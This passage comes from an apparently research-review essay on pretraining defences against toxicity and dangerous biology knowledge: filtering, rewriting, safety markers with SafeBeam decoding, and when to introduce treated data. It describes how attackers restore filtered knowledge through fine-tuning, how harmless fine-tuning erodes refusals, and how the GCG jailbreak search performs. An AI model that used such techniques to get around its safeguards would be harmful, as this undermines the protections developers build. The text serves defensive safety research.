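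| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | 90.2 | 75.6 | 55.0 | 19.8 |
| Pages with listed words | 79% | 90.7 | 81.8 | 74.7 | 31.8 |

Stricter filters reduced both models' toxic writing and their ability to recognise toxicity. Removing all text with a toxicity score above 0.5 cut toxic writing in response to non-toxic prompts by more than a quarter, while recognition fell by only 0.6 points on ToxiGen and 2.3 on DynaHate. Recognition fell sharply only under the strictest filter, and only on DynaHate.

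Small differences in the table mean little, because Longpre and colleagues give two sets of scores for unfiltered C4 that differ by 1.9 points on one recognition test. But average recognition over four tests fell with every stricter threshold on both C4 and the Pile, which is unlikely to be noise. The smaller corpus doesn't explain the fall either, since a quality filter that discarded more than half of C4 raised average recognition by 1.8%, although it also made toxic writing about 10% more common.

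The first row of the table comes from an inverse filter, which removes the least toxic documents. It made the model better at recognising toxic text, and Longpre and colleagues recommend it to developers who need a model for that. Like adding 4chan posts, the filter raises the share of toxic text, but by less than a tenth. The model also got better at answering questions unrelated to toxicity, so the filter may have helped partly by removing text that was of little use for training.

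Li and colleagues' clean data is closest to the last row, because the standard version of C4 excludes pages containing words on a blocklist. Keeping those pages would be another way to improve recognition of toxicity. In Longpre and colleagues' models, it raised scores by 2.4 points on DynaHate but only 0.4 on ToxiGen.

These models were trained on about 185 billion tokens, nine times as many as Li and colleagues' C4-only model, so filtering can weaken recognition even in longer training runs. But the models were fine-tuned on thousands of labelled examples before their recognition was scored. A model could score well after fine-tuning even if it had no usable toxicity direction beforehand. Longpre and colleagues didn't probe or steer their models, so it remains unknown whether filtering made toxicity harder to suppress.

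### Missing knowledge and unwanted tendencies

Filtering has worked better against dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep open models, whose weights anyone can download and retrain, ignorant of biology that could help someone build a weapon. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strict filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical words, which was 8% to 9% of the documents. In a milder version, a classifier restored harmless documents in the final stage of training.

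On multiple-choice questions about this kind of biology, where guessing gives 25%, the model with the milder filter scored 34% and the unfiltered model 44%. The filtered model's general knowledge was only slightly lower, at 44.7% on MMLU compared with 45.7%. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on biology papers. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, whereas safeguards added in post-training usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if the prompt contained it.

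Li and colleagues' result seems to contradict this, but both can be true. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering is effective at keeping knowledge out of a model but not at preventing tendencies. A laboratory protocol consists of precise facts that appear in few documents. If a model has never seen them, no steering vector can bring them out, and an attacker has to supply them. By contrast, a model can assemble an insult from words that are common in ordinary text. Even after Longpre and colleagues' strictest filter, 55% of toxic prompts produced at least one toxic continuation.

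To avoid toxicity, a model also has to distinguish abuse from criticism, jokes and quotations, which is easier if it has seen examples of each. By contrast, a model that doesn't know a protocol will fail to write it whether or not it recognises the subject.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether an attacker can restore an ability, while Li and colleagues mainly tested whether a developer can suppress a behaviour. A developer could succeed in suppressing toxicity in a model pretrained on 4chan posts, and an attacker could still easily restore it. Lee and colleagues found that DPO left GPT-2's toxic vectors in place, which suggests that an attacker could undo the suppression by retraining the model.

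O'Brien and colleagues tested their explanation on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). One was trained on ordinary web text and the other on web text filtered for toxic and harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. This supports the explanation, but the test measured knowledge as well as willingness to comply, because its grader rewarded correct and specific answers to harmful requests.

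Circuit breaking, a post-training method, protected models trained on filtered text. It makes a model's activations for harmful text perpendicular to what they were before. Its success suggests that these models can still represent harmful requests clearly enough for post-training to work.

In the case of toxicity, knowledge is hard to separate from tendency. The coded slurs used on /pol/ are more like precise facts than ordinary swear words are. A filter might keep a model from learning these slurs, but the model would then also fail to recognise them when people use them.

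### Rewriting

Rewriting keeps the subject of a harmful text and removes or explains the harm. Maini and colleagues gave each document in a web corpus a safety score from 0 (safe) to 5. A language model rewrote documents scoring 1 to 3 as lessons, conversations and other texts that put the material in context. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains lynchings to a child. Documents scoring 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. Maini and colleagues also turned these dialogues into educational texts about ethics.

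They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on several combinations of this material and then trained all of them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, after which the models complied with almost none. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, because even harmless fine-tuning often erodes refusals. The table shows how many harmful requests succeeded afterwards.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
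|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus texts about ethics | 20.0% |

The model trained only on the safest documents did 5 points worse than the one trained on raw text. Maini and colleagues argue, much as Li and colleagues would, that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. But the gap is modest, and the safe documents may also have contained less information in general.

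Rewritten documents more than closed this gap, so the model benefited from the subject matter without the original wording. This weakens the case for training on raw toxic text, at least as a defence against harmful requests. The last two rows are weaker evidence about exposure, because refusals and texts about ethics directly show a model how to behave, much as post-training does. They could therefore help even a model that had already seen plenty of unsafe text.

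In *Generative Data Refinement*, Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 rewrote the 4chan posts and lowered their average Perspective score from 0.19 to 0.13. The starting score is surprisingly low. Papasavva and colleagues found that 37% of posts score above 0.5 for toxicity, so the average would be at least 0.185 even if the rest scored zero. The 0.19 may therefore be an average over several of Perspective's categories, some of them rarer than general toxicity.

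The researchers also had Gemini turn facts from the original posts into quiz questions. After fine-tuning on the rewritten posts, a smaller Gemini model answered 92% of 5,000 questions correctly, more than it had before. This shows that many facts survived the rewriting. To measure how many were lost, the researchers would also have needed to fine-tune the same model on the original posts.

Some of the board's style survived too. Gemini Pro failed to identify the fine-tuned model's answers as machine-written 31% of the time, up from 4% before fine-tuning. The rewritten posts were also about as varied as the originals and much more varied than conversations Gemini invented. Rewritten posts may therefore control for 4chan's style better than one would expect of machine-edited text. However, the researchers only fine-tuned existing models on them and didn't measure how the models represented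 toxicity.

Rewriting doesn't always help. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the facts in biology papers with false ones and added the altered papers to the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on dangerous biology. The researchers suspect that the vocabulary helped the models guess the answers. If so, a rewritten text can still familiarise a model with its subject, which is a drawback if the aim is to keep the model ignorant of that subject but could be an advantage if the model needs to recognise toxicity.

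The methods also differ in how much computation they need. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. Rewriting a whole dataset with a language model can take about a third as much computation as training on it. However, developers can reuse the rewritten data, and they would usually rewrite only the harmful part.

### Labelling

A label leaves the toxic text unchanged and tells the model what kind of text it is. Without labels, a model learns to imitate the whole mixture:

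P(text) = P(toxic) × P(text | toxic) + P(non-toxic) × P(text | non-toxic)

If every training text starts with a label marking it as toxic or non-toxic, the model learns a separate probability distribution over text for each label. The developer can then put the non-toxic label in front of every prompt. The model still learns about toxicity from the toxic text, but the share of toxic text in the corpus no longer determines how often the model produces abusive output.

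MEDA and INST, two methods from 2023, write labels into the training text. MEDA adds a toxicity score, and INST adds an instruction in words. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues conditioned the model on scores for how well a text matches human preferences. According to Maini and colleagues, in models with around 100 million parameters, this led to lower toxicity than fine-tuning did.

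Maini and colleagues inserted a special marker at random into potentially unsafe passages, at 5% of the positions, and never into safe ones. The model learns to predict the marker like any other token, so the marker's probability serves as a warning that the text may be unsafe. At each step, their generation method, SafeBeam, extends several candidate texts, calculates how likely the marker is to come next in each, and discards the half with the highest probabilities. It then keeps the most probable of the remaining candidates.

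When the researchers added markers during pretraining, about 8% of harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics fine-tuning, compared with about 30% when they added markers only during instruction tuning. They conclude that markers need to be present from the start. But the 8% matches their result for the full method, which also includes rewritten documents, refusals and SafeBeam, so the comparison probably overstates the effect of adding markers earlier.

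Markers could also improve the model's representation of toxicity without any extra toxic text. The model can't predict a marker well unless it recognises unsafe text, so in terms of the toy networks, a marker raises the importance of toxicity instead of its frequency.

The marker also encourages a linear representation. To make the marker likely in unsafe text and unlikely elsewhere, training has to ensure that in unsafe text, the dot product of the final activation with the marker's output vector increases relative to the dot products for other tokens. The marker's output vector then behaves much like the weights of a linear probe.

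At a rate of 5%, the first marker appears after about 20 tokens on average, and from then on the model can predict more markers simply because it has seen one. The markers therefore reward recognition of the content mainly near the start of each passage. Placing them only at the end would avoid this shortcut but give the model fewer chances to learn from them.

### When the treated data enters training

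In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, some of the same researchers tested how the timing of these interventions affects both behaviour and representations. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, using only safe text until they added the rewritten documents and refusals after 0%, 20% or 60% of training. For comparison, they trained one model only on safe text, which they call the 100% setting. They ran the experiment with and without markers.

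Under ordinary sampling, the base models were safest when the new data was introduced after 20% or 60% of training, and the safe-only model was the least safe. The pattern was similar after instruction tuning. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, starting immediately was best at all three stages.

The results differed for GCG, the automated search for prompts that make a model comply. Under ordinary sampling, timing had no clear effect on its success. With SafeBeam, the models that started at 20% or 60% were much more resistant than those that started immediately or never.

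The treated data did little harm to general ability. Average accuracy on seven tests was 37.2% with an immediate start and 36.1% with safe text only. The difference was larger on trivia questions, at 12.7% and 6.0%. The researchers credit the quality of the synthetic text. The rewritten documents may also preserve facts that a filter would remove.

The researchers trained linear probes on the final layer's activations at the last token of 500 safe and 500 unsafe web texts. Earlier starts separated safe and unsafe text slightly better without markers and much better with them. The first and middle layers showed similar trends but separated the texts less well overall.

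The labels for these probes came from the same kind of safety scoring that determined which passages received markers, so a model trained with markers had practised something very close to the probe's task throughout pretraining. Its cleaner separation may show that it had learned the scoring rules rather than a better general concept of harm. The researchers also don't report the angles between features, so their results don't show whether entanglement fell.

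The safe-only model's poor result supports Li and colleagues' view that a model benefits from some exposure to harmful material. However, the safer models were trained on much of this material in rewritten form. Learning about abuse may matter more than training on the original text. If so, developers could get the benefit without teaching the model to imitate 4chan.

The cleanest representation didn't always produce the safest behaviour. Li and colleagues found that recognition kept improving up to 25% 4chan text, but steering worked best at 10%. In the timing experiment, starting immediately gave the best separation, but starting later usually gave safer models under ordinary sampling. Starting immediately was usually best with SafeBeam, which depends on how well the model predicts the marker, so a cleaner representation may help mainly when a method uses it.

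The timing experiment can't show what raw toxic text does, because the researchers added it only after rewriting or marking it. The versions with markers seem to include the original unsafe passages, while those without markers contain only rewritten text and refusals. If so, their larger effect on the probes could come from the passages as well as the markers. Starting earlier also meant using more treated data in total. The researchers point out that safety didn't rise steadily with the amount of this data, but separation did improve with earlier starts, so the amount could still explain the probe results. Their definition of unsafe text also covers more than toxic language.

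Researchers could use Li and colleagues' setup to compare these methods directly. They could pretrain three otherwise identical models on C4 plus the same 4chan posts in raw, marked or rewritten form, pretrain a fourth with more C4 in place of the posts, and then probe and steer all four. The marked posts are the most interesting case because they would expose the model to the same abuse as the raw posts while letting the developer ask for unmarked text by default. If the model trained on marked posts were as easy to steer as the one trained on raw posts, developers wouldn't have to accept a more toxic base model to get a better representation of toxicity.
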